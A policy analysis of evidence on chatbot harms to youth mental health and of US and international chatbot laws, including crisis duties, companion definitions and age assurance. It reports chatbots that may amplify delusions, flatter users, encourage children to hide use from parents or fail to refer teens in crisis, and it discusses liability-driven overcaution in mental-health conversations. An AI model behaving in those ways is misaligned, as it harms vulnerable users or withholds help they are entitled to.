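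Cohort studies follow the same people over time, so they can help establish the order of events. So far they have mostly examined users' relationships with chatbots. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) set out to trace how users' bonds with AI companions begin and grow, and what follows from them. One early longitudinal study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks, found no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health.

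Suicidal behaviour is harder to study because it is rare and researchers can't ethically leave a participant in danger to see what happens. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, lists prospective studies as a research priority. It suggests recruiting high-risk adolescents, for example from a psychiatric ward, and repeatedly recording their chatbot use, their suicidal thoughts and whether they get treatment. The measurements would have to be frequent enough to detect changes within a single person. If a participant's suicidal thoughts regularly intensified after long chats, and not before them, that would be far better evidence than anything now available.

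### Who confides in chatbots, and which deaths make the news

A confounder is a third factor that makes two things appear together even if neither causes the other. The main confounder here is distress, because people who are struggling use chatbots more. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) found that young people in RAND's sample who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had nearly twice the odds of seeking a chatbot's advice. The Common Sense Media survey described earlier found a similar pattern with loneliness.

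The link may be closer still for suicide. Feeling like a burden on others is associated with suicidal thoughts, and it is also a reason to confide in a machine instead of a parent. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed people with psychiatric diagnoses or serious symptoms, including suicidal ideation, about how they had used AI for support. All of them had turned to AI while in distress, so the study can describe those exchanges but has no non-users for comparison.

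Even a detailed record of one person's use can be hard to interpret. Adam Raine's parents say his use of ChatGPT rose steeply in the months before he died. ChatGPT may have deepened his despair, growing despair may have led him to use it more, or both.

Confounding can also hide benefits. If the most troubled teenagers turn to a chatbot and it helps them a little, they will probably still have worse mental health than classmates who never needed it.

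Publicity distorts the evidence in a different way. A death becomes known as a chatbot case when somebody finds the messages and is willing to talk about them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If her phone had stayed locked, her death would not have been linked to a chatbot. Reporters also seldom hear about people who had similar conversations and came to no harm. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how many such deaths occur and to how such conversations usually end.

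In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found "no clear evidence that chatbot usage causes any particular mental health issue" and noted the lack of systematic studies. It also cited research suggesting that chatbots may amplify delusional thinking in already vulnerable people. Since then, the RAND survey, the 185 reports and the study of people in distress have added users' accounts and better figures on use, but none has the comparison needed to establish whether chatbots cause harm.

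This is weak reassurance for operators, since researchers have hardly begun to study these harms. Much of the data they need belongs to the companies, and outsiders have little access to it. Chatbots have probably made some people's mental health worse, mostly people who were already ill, but nobody yet knows how many.

### Evidence that chatbots help

The best evidence of benefit is for chatbots built for mental health. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* cites evaluations of two of these, Woebot and Wysa, that suggest improvements in depression and anxiety, but it calls the evidence preliminary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the effect of specialist chatbots on depression at small to moderate and endorses them only for low-risk uses. A randomised trial cited in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* also found a benefit from a chatbot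 whose language model was specially trained to discuss mental-health symptoms. Østergaard is unimpressed by the trials so far and wants chatbots tested as rigorously as other treatments.

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the chatbot, so distressed people don't all end up in one group. Research on benefit is ahead of research on harm in using such trials. But some therapy bots are rule-based. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* explains that these bots follow a decision tree to predefined replies. They can't make up a dangerous answer as ChatGPT can. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that many people in crisis use general-purpose chatbots. The reports of harm come from these products, which most of the good trials don't test.

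The evidence that companions and general-purpose assistants benefit users comes mainly from users' own reports. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* notes that some suicidal users find chatbots helpful for emotional connection, and that a small proportion of AI-companion users say the companion prevented a suicide attempt. These accounts deserve to be taken as seriously as the families', but neither can show what would have happened without the chatbot. Surveys of users also leave out those who died by suicide. The review adds that a chatbot can feel helpful without being safe, and that using one may delay professional care.

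A safety duty can take away help along with harm. Suppose a law required operators to end every conversation in which a user mentions suicide. On OpenAI's estimate, more than a million people a week would be cut off mid-conversation. Whether the rule did more good than harm would depend on how many of them the chatbot was calming and how many it was making worse, and there are no reliable numbers for either group. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off someone in crisis may itself be a harm. Some people also avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will, and most of the adolescents in RAND's survey who sought a chatbot's advice hadn't told anyone. Without a chatbot, some of them may not talk to anyone, at least that night. It is therefore less risky to require better replies than to require operators to end the conversation.

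### What a rule must prove and what a damages claim must prove

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early, they may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful, and if they wait, they may leave people unprotected. How much proof they need depends on how serious a mistake would be. Showing a helpline number has little downside, even if chatbots turn out to be harmless. OpenAI's estimates are enough to justify it, because they show that many users could need the number. Barring all minors from chatbots could do a lot of harm if some of them are getting real help. A lawmaker proposing a ban should have evidence that chatbots do young people more harm than good overall, and such evidence doesn't exist.

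Østergaard says that it is hard to prove a causal link, but that there is enough evidence to stop leaving companies to judge the safety of their own products. Both can be right, because a regulator can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a scientist needs to claim a cause. American courts may require stronger evidence if a rule restricts speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed correlation rather than cause.

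A family seeking damages must generally show that the product more likely than not caused a particular person's injury, though it needs less evidence about the effects on everyone else. California courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the injury, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. The conduct need not be the only cause, so a history of depression doesn't by itself defeat the claim.

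Statistics alone rarely meet this standard. If users of a product have *R* times the risk of otherwise similar non-users, and the product is responsible for all of the difference, then it caused (*R* − 1)/*R* of the users' cases. That share is more than half only when *R* is greater than 2, a threshold some American courts have applied in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. Even if AI use explained all of the 50% higher odds of depression among middle-aged daily users, it would have caused at most a third of their cases. A claimant with no other evidence would probably lose, although a public-health official would consider the effect very large.

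Families such as the Raines have transcripts that can show which reply came before which act, and whether the user wrote about acting on the reply. A jury still has to decide what the Raines' son would have done without the chatbot, but it would be deciding about one boy and would have months of his messages as evidence.

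## Choosing the form of the rule and the products it covers

A lawmaker who decides to act must choose what kind of rule to write and which products it covers. American legislatures have worked with five kinds of rule: bar minors from using chatbots, list the features a chatbot must have, ban chatbots that are capable of harm, impose a general duty of care, or require disclosure and leave the rest to parents. Most laws combine several of these. They differ mainly in whether the legislature, the company, a judge or a parent decides what is safe enough.

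### Keeping minors out

The GUARD Act, a federal bill from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026). The bill would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves.

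In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its Characters. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group, says the company already limits minors' access in the way the GUARD Act would require.

Under this form of rule, an engineer builds a dependable age check and can leave the model unchanged. Nobody has to work out which replies are safe for a lonely 14-year-old, because she can't use the chatbot. But she also loses whatever help it was giving her, and she may move to an app that doesn't check ages.

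The effect of a ban also depends heavily on how it defines a companion. An article in The Fulcrum argues that a companion ban would miss general-purpose chatbots with human-like designs, the kind Adam Raine used. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil-liberties groups consider the bill's language too broad. Both objections have merit, because a definition wide enough to include ChatGPT would take a homework tool away from millions of teenagers, while a narrow one would leave out the assistant most of them use.

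According to Roll Call, the committee narrowed the bill so that its age-verification rules apply only to companion chatbots. It also softened the criminal provision, which had originally made it a crime to offer a chatbot that merely posed a risk of sexual conversation with a minor.

### Listing required features

Adam's Law is almost detailed enough to serve as an engineering specification. The enacted text (reproduced in CalMatters, 2026) requires default settings for memory, notifications and time. It also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing fourteen listed things with a child. These include discouraging the child from telling an adult about a health or safety concern, claiming to be conscious, asking for purchases to keep the relationship going, and encouraging the child to hide the chatbot from parents.

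A product team can turn such a list into tasks immediately, and a regulator can use it to check compliance. But the list will become outdated. Its drafters were thinking of chatbots that flatter, flirt and send notifications, and a product in 2029 may hold a child's attention in a way nobody thought to prohibit. The law's separate requirement to assess covered harms before release partly addresses this problem.

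The definition of "operator" is another weakness, because most of the duties apply only to operators that allow child users. A company that bars children only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so, and it faces penalties if it fails. For a small company, this may be much cheaper than meeting the full set of duties, so the law gives companies a reason to exclude children instead of making chatbots safer for them. The American Innovators Network objected, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis, that the bill's costs would fall disproportionately on startups. The signed law exempts operators with under $500 million in annual revenue from independent audits until 2032, but not from the other duties.

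Operators can also skip the age check and give every user the children's protections, which might suit a maths-tutoring chatbot but would ruin a romance app.

A list gives an engineer certainty only if its items are specific. New York's S9051B is also a list, in this case of banned behaviours, but Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

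### Banning chatbots "capable of" harm

According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut's law instead forbids offering a companion bot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Its list of these interactions is longer than other states' lists and includes offering mental-health services, with tightly defined exceptions.

This form makes the company, which knows its product best, responsible for solving the problem and lets it choose how. It also means a company can't comply just by installing every required feature if its product is still dangerous.

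But an engineer can't show that a language model is incapable of giving a particular reply. The model generates its words partly by chance, so safety training can make a bad reply rarer but not impossible. Suppose a harmful exchange occurs in one conversation per million, and minors hold ten million conversations a month. The operator should expect about ten harmful exchanges every month, and the chance of having none is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000, or roughly one in 22,000. The harm is therefore foreseeable. Read literally, the Connecticut test would fail even a model safer than most human advisers.

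Courts may read "reasonably foreseeable" more generously and excuse very rare failures. But a cautious company won't want to be the test case, and its simplest precaution is to refuse minors in Connecticut. California's AB 1064 used almost the same test. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), it would have barred companion chatbots for minors unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. Governor Newsom feared that the bill would become a total ban, and that concern applies equally to Connecticut's law. A legislature should exclude minors explicitly if that is its aim, and otherwise set a tolerable failure rate or require reasonable measures.

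### A general duty of care

A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm but does not specify them. The company has to look for risks in its own product, fix them in proportion to their seriousness, and keep records that would satisfy a sceptical judge. This form of rule stays relevant longest, because it covers a new danger as soon as a reasonable company would notice it. Its drawback is that a company may not learn what counted as "reasonable" until a court rules.

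The idea is furthest along in Congress. The Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act would impose such a duty on the online platforms it covers, and a Senate committee voted unanimously in August 2026 to send the bill to the floor (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The House has passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

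Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to write a duty of care specifically for chatbots and to require safety evaluations for minors, with public results. It argues that companies drop voluntary safeguards when they become inconvenient, and points out that large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also cites Common Sense Media's October 2026 rating of ChatGPT for Teens as an "unacceptable risk", partly because the product didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The group says OpenAI could probably have caught this before release under a duty of care with required risk assessments. That is plausible, but OpenAI would have caught it through the risk assessment, which a legislature can require without imposing a general duty of care.

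Ambrose (2026) makes the opposing case in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank. Ambrose argues that "harm" is subjective, so a duty to prevent it would complicate compliance and attract expensive, frivolous lawsuits. Nervous companies would then restrict useful conversations about mental health, eating disorders or sexuality, possibly for adults too. Ambrose prefers targeted rules: a flag that parents set once on a device to mark its user as a child, good parental controls, labels on paid content, and crisis referrals.

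Brandie Nonnecke, policy director at Americans for Responsible Innovation, answers several of these points in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (2026). She argues that a reasonableness standard adjusts to circumstances, so a court would be unlikely to hold a startup to the same standard as a large company. She also argues that parents can't anticipate every new way a chatbot might manipulate a child. She disputes the claim that regulation kills innovation, saying that the car and toy industries are tightly regulated and still contribute $1.2 trillion and $155 billion a year, respectively, to the American economy.

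The comparison with cars helps her less than she thinks, because car-safety law works largely through detailed federal standards for things like brakes and seat belts. That makes it a better precedent for a feature list. The five-star crash ratings that she credits with a "race-to-the-top" are a disclosure scheme, which is much closer to Ambrose's position. However, regulators can also order a recall for a dangerous defect that no standard covers, and that power resembles a duty of care.

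Ambrose's warning about overcaution is the strongest part of the opposing case. A company that can be sued over a bad conversation about suicide, but not over a refusal to talk, will refuse. But any liability creates this pressure, including liability under a list. And American companies already face negligence claims. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* includes failure to meet a duty of care, defective design and failure to warn among the standard theories in chatbot lawsuits. A statutory duty would therefore change less than either side suggests. It would mainly establish that the duty exists and let a regulator enforce it before a child is hurt.

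EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill from the privacy group and two partners, builds more directly on existing liability law. It treats a chatbot as a product and would hold its maker responsible in the same way as the maker of a charger that starts a fire.

One draft of California's Adam's Law imposed a general duty on operators to ensure that a companion chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of a covered harm to a minor. The enacted version instead requires them to mitigate the risks that their own assessment identifies. This duty of care gives companies an incentive to look less hard, because they would then find fewer risks to fix. A better rule would combine a short list of specific features, so that companies know the minimum, with a general duty to address serious dangers the list omits.

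### Disclosure and parental tools

The lightest form of rule requires companies to tell users that the chatbot is a machine, publish a safety policy, and provide settings for parents. Engineers can build all of these into the app without retraining the model. This form interferes least with what a chatbot may say, and it lets families make different choices. Ambrose observes that a feature that harms one child may be valuable to another, and praises a Senate bill, the CHATBOT Act, for letting parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications.

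Notices are the weak half of this form of rule. The Fulcrum article questions whether an occasional line of text can work when everything else about the chatbot suggests a person, and proposes instead that chatbots for under-18s not be personified by default. Ambrose also considers warning labels and disclosures mostly ineffective. So nearly all the protection has to come from parents, but Americans for Responsible Innovation note that teenagers may choose less protected chatbots without their parents knowing.

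The two think tanks agree more than their titles suggest. Ambrose supports crisis-referral rules like the one in SB 243, and all twelve state laws contain one. They disagree mainly about the design of ordinary conversation. Ambrose advises lawmakers not to regulate time limits or make sycophancy a "scapegoat". Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, introducing the group's report *Growing Up With Chatbots*, complains that current and proposed safeguards concentrate on age gates and parental controls, and that few of them make the underlying models safer.

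Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) divides the problem into missing guardrails, business models that profit from attachment, and damage to social development. Crisis rules address missing guardrails, and a feature list can restrict some of the tricks that produce attachment. Only exclusion directly targets damage to social development, where the evidence of harm is weakest.

### What counts as a companion chatbot

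Adam's Law borrows SB 243's definition, which depends on what a chatbot can do rather than on how a company markets it or whether a particular child treats it as a friend. To be covered, a system must have a natural-language interface, give "adaptive, human-like responses", and be able to meet a user's social needs and "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

Adam's Law switches persistent memory off by default for children, but the chatbot stays covered because it is still able to sustain a relationship. If the definition required a chatbot to remember its users, switching memory off might take the product outside the law and so remove every other protection.

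Oregon's definition instead covers only systems designed to simulate companionship by doing all three of the following: keeping information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and sustaining a dialogue on personal matters. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) sets this definition beside those of California and Washington. An operator could remove any one of these features and argue that the law no longer applies. This loophole is fairly benign, since a chatbot that never asks a child unprompted how she is feeling has less of the pull that worried Oregon's legislators.

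Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use a broader definition, which Tobey and colleagues quote as any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video. This test doesn't depend on whether the bot builds relationships or meets social needs, and ChatGPT plainly meets it. A shoe shop's customer-service chatbot does too, so the exemptions largely determine which products these states' rules cover.

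Even the narrower definitions leave it unclear whether some products are covered. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether a customer's repeated chats with a company's service bot might count as a "sustained" relationship. IAPP warns that a chatbot a business uses to build brand loyalty may fall under Washington's definition.

Ambrose wants a firmer distinction between companions and assistants. She notes that an early version of the federal CHAT Act would have covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and even Siri, which their makers did not design as companions. She welcomes a July 2026 rewrite that sorts chatbots into tiers. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes instead that separating "AI companions" from other chatbots is not meaningful for policy. It found that documented emotional harms generally involved people seeking intimacy or mental-health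 support, whichever product they used. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* adds that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI all offer companion features.

Virginia's view fits the known cases better, including Adam Raine's. Ambrose is right that a retailer's bot poses little risk of emotional dependence, but the rule can exempt such bots.

### Exemptions and the lobbying over them

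California, Oregon and Washington all exempt customer-service tools, some business software and limited video-game characters. The conditions attached to these exemptions matter more than the categories, as Gluck's comparison makes clear:

- **Business tools:** California exempts a bot used "only" for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. Washington adds that the bot must not both sustain a relationship and produce replies likely to elicit emotional responses.
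- **Video games:** The exempt character must stick to the game. In all three states it loses the exemption if it can discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct.
- **Education:** Washington exempts narrow, curriculum-based tools that don't offer open-ended companionship. Oregon exempts software that operates solely for education.
- **Voice assistants:** California and Washington exempt a smart speaker only if it doesn't sustain a relationship or elicit emotional responses. Oregon exempts it without that condition.

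The last of these could become important because companies are putting capable language models into household speakers. A speaker that talks with a nine-year-old at bedtime about her worries could count as a companion in Sacramento but be exempt in Portland.

Adam's Law has two exemptions of its own, for chatbots that colleges provide exclusively for educational settings and for those that employers provide exclusively to staff. It has no similar exemption for schools below college level.

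Exemptions determine which companies must comply with a law, so companies have a strong reason to influence them. McQue reported in 2026 that Google was helping to write chatbot safety laws. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examines similar bills in several states and finds that they carefully word the conditions under which the rules for children apply. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, while Arizona's covered only minors who hold an account. Safety advocates told Transformer that a company could therefore have good reason to think a user was a child and still avoid the extra duties, for instance because the child had never registered. Such conditions work as exemptions, though they appear in a different part of the bill.

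The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also criticised these provisions, though on different grounds. This is some evidence against the idea that the industry dictated them.

In the slowtechrevolution blog post *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*, a campaigner who testified beside Juliana Peralta's mother called Colorado's HB 26-1263 "worse than doing nothing" and wrote that large technology companies were promoting similar bills across the country. Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* asks for modest federal rules requiring interaction guidelines, disclaimers that chatbots aren't sentient, a ban on gamified rewards, and a protocol that pauses self-harm conversations and directs the user to help. Colorado does restrict rewards, but it also requires operators to estimate users' ages and to escalate repeated signs of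 crisis, neither of which is on Google's list. Google may well have shaped the bill, but these additional requirements make it hard to call the resulting law worse than nothing.

### The state laws compared

Tobey and colleagues counted twelve states with companion-chatbot laws on 1 September 2026. Adam's Law and New York's S9051B came later but don't change the total, because both states were already counted. Other counts use different criteria. Ambrose, for example, includes New Hampshire among the states that require crisis referrals.

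The table draws on Tobey and colleagues, Gluck, LaCasse and the Future of Privacy Forum. In the scope column, "relationship" means that the law covers human-like chatbots that can sustain a relationship over many conversations.

| State | Scope | Trigger for minors' protections | Crisis duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Relationship, plus capable of meeting social needs | SB 243: operator knows the user is a minor. Adam's Law: operator determines age or protects everyone | Referral; Adam's Law adds a parent alert or direct helpline link for imminent threats | 1 January 2026; most of Adam's Law 1 July 2027 |
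| Colorado | Simulates human conversation | Operator must use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age | Referral, with escalation for repeated or severe signs | 2027 |
| Connecticut | Simulates human conversation | Offering the chatbot to a minor | Detection and referral | October 2026 or 2027: accounts differ |
| Georgia | Relationship | Age estimate, where proportionate to the risk of sexual content | Referral, with escalation | 2027 |
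| Hawaii | Relationship | Knowledge of age | Referral, with evidence-based measurement of suicidal ideation | In force by September 2026 |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Simulates human conversation | Knowledge of age | Detection and referral | 2027 |
| New York | 2025 law: refers to remembering users and unprompted questions. S9051B: exempts some single-topic tools | 2025 law: no special protections. S9051B: operator checks age by several methods | Detection and referral | 5 November 2025; S9051B 1 January 2027 |
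| Oregon | Memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue, all together | Knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor | Referral, then further intervention based on clinical practice | 1 January 2027 |
| Rhode Island | Relationship | No special protections | Detection and referral | 2027 |
| Washington | Relationship | Knows the user is a minor, or the chatbot is directed to minors | Referral; covers eating disorders too | 1 January 2027 |

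The wording of the knowledge test varies, but Tobey and colleagues report that it usually covers operators who know or have reason to know that the user is a minor. They say Connecticut's requirements start in 2027, while Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* (2026) gives 1 October 2026. Operators in Connecticut should plan for the earlier date.

In *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (2026), Andrew Eichen and Brenda Leong, lawyers at ZwillGen, consider the laws more alike than different and describe a shared basic structure. The crisis column supports this view, but the differences in the trigger column support critics who complain of a patchwork. If a user writes about her eighth-grade homework, an operator in Oregon probably has reason to believe she is a minor. Under SB 243, the same operator can say that it doesn't *know* she is. Washington's phrase "directed to minors"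 may reach services whose marketing appeals to children, but Gluck points out that the law neither defines the phrase nor lets an agency clarify it.

Smaller differences between state laws push companies towards the strictest version. Washington requires operators to remind minors every hour that the chatbot isn't human, while Oregon requires the reminder every three hours. Gluck suggests that some operators may send the hourly reminder to everyone, because that is simpler than sorting users by age and state. One state's rule can then determine the design used across the country, unless Congress overrides state law.

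### China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia

Governments outside the United States have mostly fitted chatbots into broader laws on AI or online content.

Article 10 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, requires providers to take effective measures to prevent minors from relying too heavily on generative AI or becoming addicted to it. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published far more detailed draft measures for AI that imitates human personality and engages users emotionally. The draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before a minor could use a service for emotional companionship. It also required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly spoke of suicide. No American state requires this, and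 complying would take a very large staff.

The European Union's AI Act has no category for companion chatbots. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age or disability and materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. This resembles the outcome definition in Adam's Law, but the test of causation is harder to meet because the harm must result from the distorted behaviour. Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act doesn't require a crisis response protocol.

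In Britain the main question has been which chatbots the law covers. The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates services where users share content with one another, search services, and pornography providers. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that the Act applies to sites where users share chatbots they have made and to chatbots that search several websites. A chatbot that only talks privately to its user and doesn't search the web could fall outside these categories, even if its replies are dangerous. The government promised in February 2026 to close this gap.

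Australia relies on industry codes that become enforceable once its online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registers them. Codes that took effect in March 2026 extend to AI companion chatbots and aim to keep children away from sexual content and material promoting suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Breaches can bring penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes restrict what a chatbot may show a child but do much less to limit flattery, memory or hours of use, so a chatbot could comply and still keep a 13-year-old talking late into the night.

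## Identifying minors and involving parents

A rule for minors protects a child only if the operator recognises that the user is a minor. Operators can't see who is typing, and children share devices or give a false age when they sign up. The laws therefore have to specify how much an operator must do to identify minors, and what parents may decide once it has identified one.

### What an operator has to know

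The most lenient trigger is actual knowledge. SB 243's protections for minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, for instance because she entered a birth date that makes her 15. An operator that never asks users their age faces little risk under this rule, and one that does ask can believe whatever they type. Age limits that rely on honesty don't keep many children out. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, notes that ChatGPT doesn't allow children under 13. Most of the 9- to 12-year-olds in Common Sense Media's survey had used a chatbot, and ChatGPT was the favourite overall, though some of these children will have used a parent's account.

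Most of the state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared also cover an operator that has reason to know a user is a minor, perhaps from a remark about school or a complaint from the child's mother. But it isn't clear who has to notice. For the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute used accounts registered to adults and told ChatGPT they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. OpenAI would struggle to claim ignorance under a reason-to-know rule if a real child did the same. Under an actual-knowledge rule, a court would first have to decide whether a company "knows" something that a user typed and no employee read.

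Reason-to-know rules also put companies that estimate users' ages at a legal disadvantage. If an operator's software rates a user as 70% likely to be 16, a prosecutor can use that score as evidence that the operator had reason to know the user was a minor, while a competitor that runs no such software produces no such evidence.

Adam's Law removes this advantage by requiring every operator to either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Colorado and Georgia also require operators to estimate age.

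### The age check in Adam's Law

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025, requires operating systems to collect a user's age when someone sets up an account on a device. When the user downloads and opens a chatbot app, the app must request an age signal from the operating system or app store. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists the signal's four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. The law treats an operator that receives the signal as having actual knowledge of the user's bracket. Most of the engineering work is attaching the signal to the right account.

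The signal is only as accurate as the age that someone entered. As passed, the Digital Age Assurance Act doesn't require the operating system to verify that age, so a tablet that a father set up for himself will identify his daughter as an adult when she uses it. But the Act requires developers to rely on their own information if it gives clear and convincing evidence of a different age.

If a browser provides no signal, Adam's Law borrows a standard from California's 2024 social media law, under which the operator must have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". The default is therefore to treat an unknown user as a child. The state's attorney general proposed rules in May 2026 on what counts as a reasonable determination, and was due to finish them by the end of the year. According to Eichen and Leong, the draft accepts face analysis, government identification and cryptographic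 proofs of age, but rejects a user's own statement of age or an age limit in the terms of service.

An adult who opens a chatbot on a laptop may have to show his face, while one who opens the same chatbot on his phone can rely on an age that nobody checked, so operators will have a reason to steer people towards their apps.

An operator may instead skip the age check and protect every user. According to the statute text on GovBuddy, however, it then may not change the default settings that the law reserves for parents unless it has actual knowledge that the user isn't a child. The operator would therefore still need an age check, but only for users who want those settings changed. For example, an adult who wants the chatbot to remember him between conversations would have to establish his age first.

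The section on age has no delayed start date, unlike the sections on default settings and advertising. It appears to apply from 1 January 2027, six months before most of the protections that depend on it.

Colorado's age-estimation requirement covers any publicly available conversational AI service. The state's attorney general released draft rules on 11 August 2026. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same techniques to satisfy both states, so one system should work for both if the final rules resemble the drafts.

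### Predicting age from behaviour

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). Engineers typically train this kind of classifier on accounts whose owners' ages they know. It learns which patterns are more common among teenagers and flags any account that scores above a threshold the company sets.

ChatGPT predicts whether a user is under 18 from signals that include the general topics she discusses, the times of day she is active, how she uses the account and how long it has existed, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. The prediction can override the birth date she gave at sign-up, and it can change as she uses the account. If the system newly classes her as under 18, she keeps her account but moves to ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and study tools that OpenAI launched in August 2026. She also gets an email and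 an invitation to verify her age. An adult can leave ChatGPT for Teens by completing an age check with Persona, an outside company, and OpenAI then stops running predictions on that account.

OpenAI admits that the system "is not perfect" but gives no error rate on the page. The best available figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The same report put ChatGPT's users under 18 at about 100 million a week, so at that rate about 12 million minors a week would have been using the adult version. The system may have improved since then.

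Nobody has published the matching figure for adults, but many have complained. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version, many of them annoyed less by the extra step than by having to hand over personal details to correct someone else's mistake. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reports that YouTube's similar system also mistook many adults for minors. OpenAI deliberately made some of these mistakes more likely. Its system chooses the safer version when it isn't confident about a user's age, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's New Age Radar*. This helps in uncertain cases but doesn't protect a teenager the system confidently takes for an adult.

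The Youth AI Safety Institute's test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days of testing. This doesn't show how often the system misses real teenagers, because adults were operating the accounts, perhaps during office hours, and new accounts give the software little history. But the institute lists a user's stated age among the system's inputs, so a plain statement that the user was 13 should have counted for more.

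Behavioural prediction also relies on account activity, so it works poorly when a child uses a chatbot without logging in, and it is least reliable in the first days after sign-up.

### Checking faces and documents

Face estimation software estimates a person's age from a selfie, using a neural network trained on photographs of people whose ages are known. It doesn't need to identify the person. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of six such programs. On a large collection of visa photos, the most accurate program was off by an average of 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 years for the best program a decade earlier, and newer programs are probably better.

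A three-year error in estimating age hardly matters for a 40-year-old, but it can let a 17-year-old pass as an adult. An operator can compensate by setting the minimum estimated age above 18. A minimum of 21 will stop more 17-year-olds, but also many people aged 18 to 20, who then have to prove their age in another way.

Proving age usually requires a document. Persona reads the date of birth from a passport, driving licence or similar card and compares the photo with a live selfie. The checks it requires vary by country, and in Italy it may ask for both a selfie and an identity document. A document is better proof of age than any estimate, provided it is genuine and belongs to the user. But some adults have no suitable document, and others will refuse to show one to a chatbot company's contractor.

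Cryptographic methods try to separate proof of age from identity. A trusted body, such as a government office, checks someone's age once and puts a signed credential on her phone. The phone can then prove to a chatbot that its owner is over 18 without revealing her name or birth date. California's draft rules allow this, and it is the most attractive option for privacy. But it works only if enough people have the credential and the person holding the phone is its owner.

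### What the errors cost

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 10% of them minors. Its age predictor correctly identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors. These figures are invented, although the share of minors is close to an estimate for ChatGPT based on reported numbers.

| | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 9 million | 1 million | 10 million |
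| Adults | 4.5 million | 85.5 million | 90 million |
| Total | 13.5 million | 86.5 million | 100 million |

The predictor misses a million minors, and a third of the people it flags are adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

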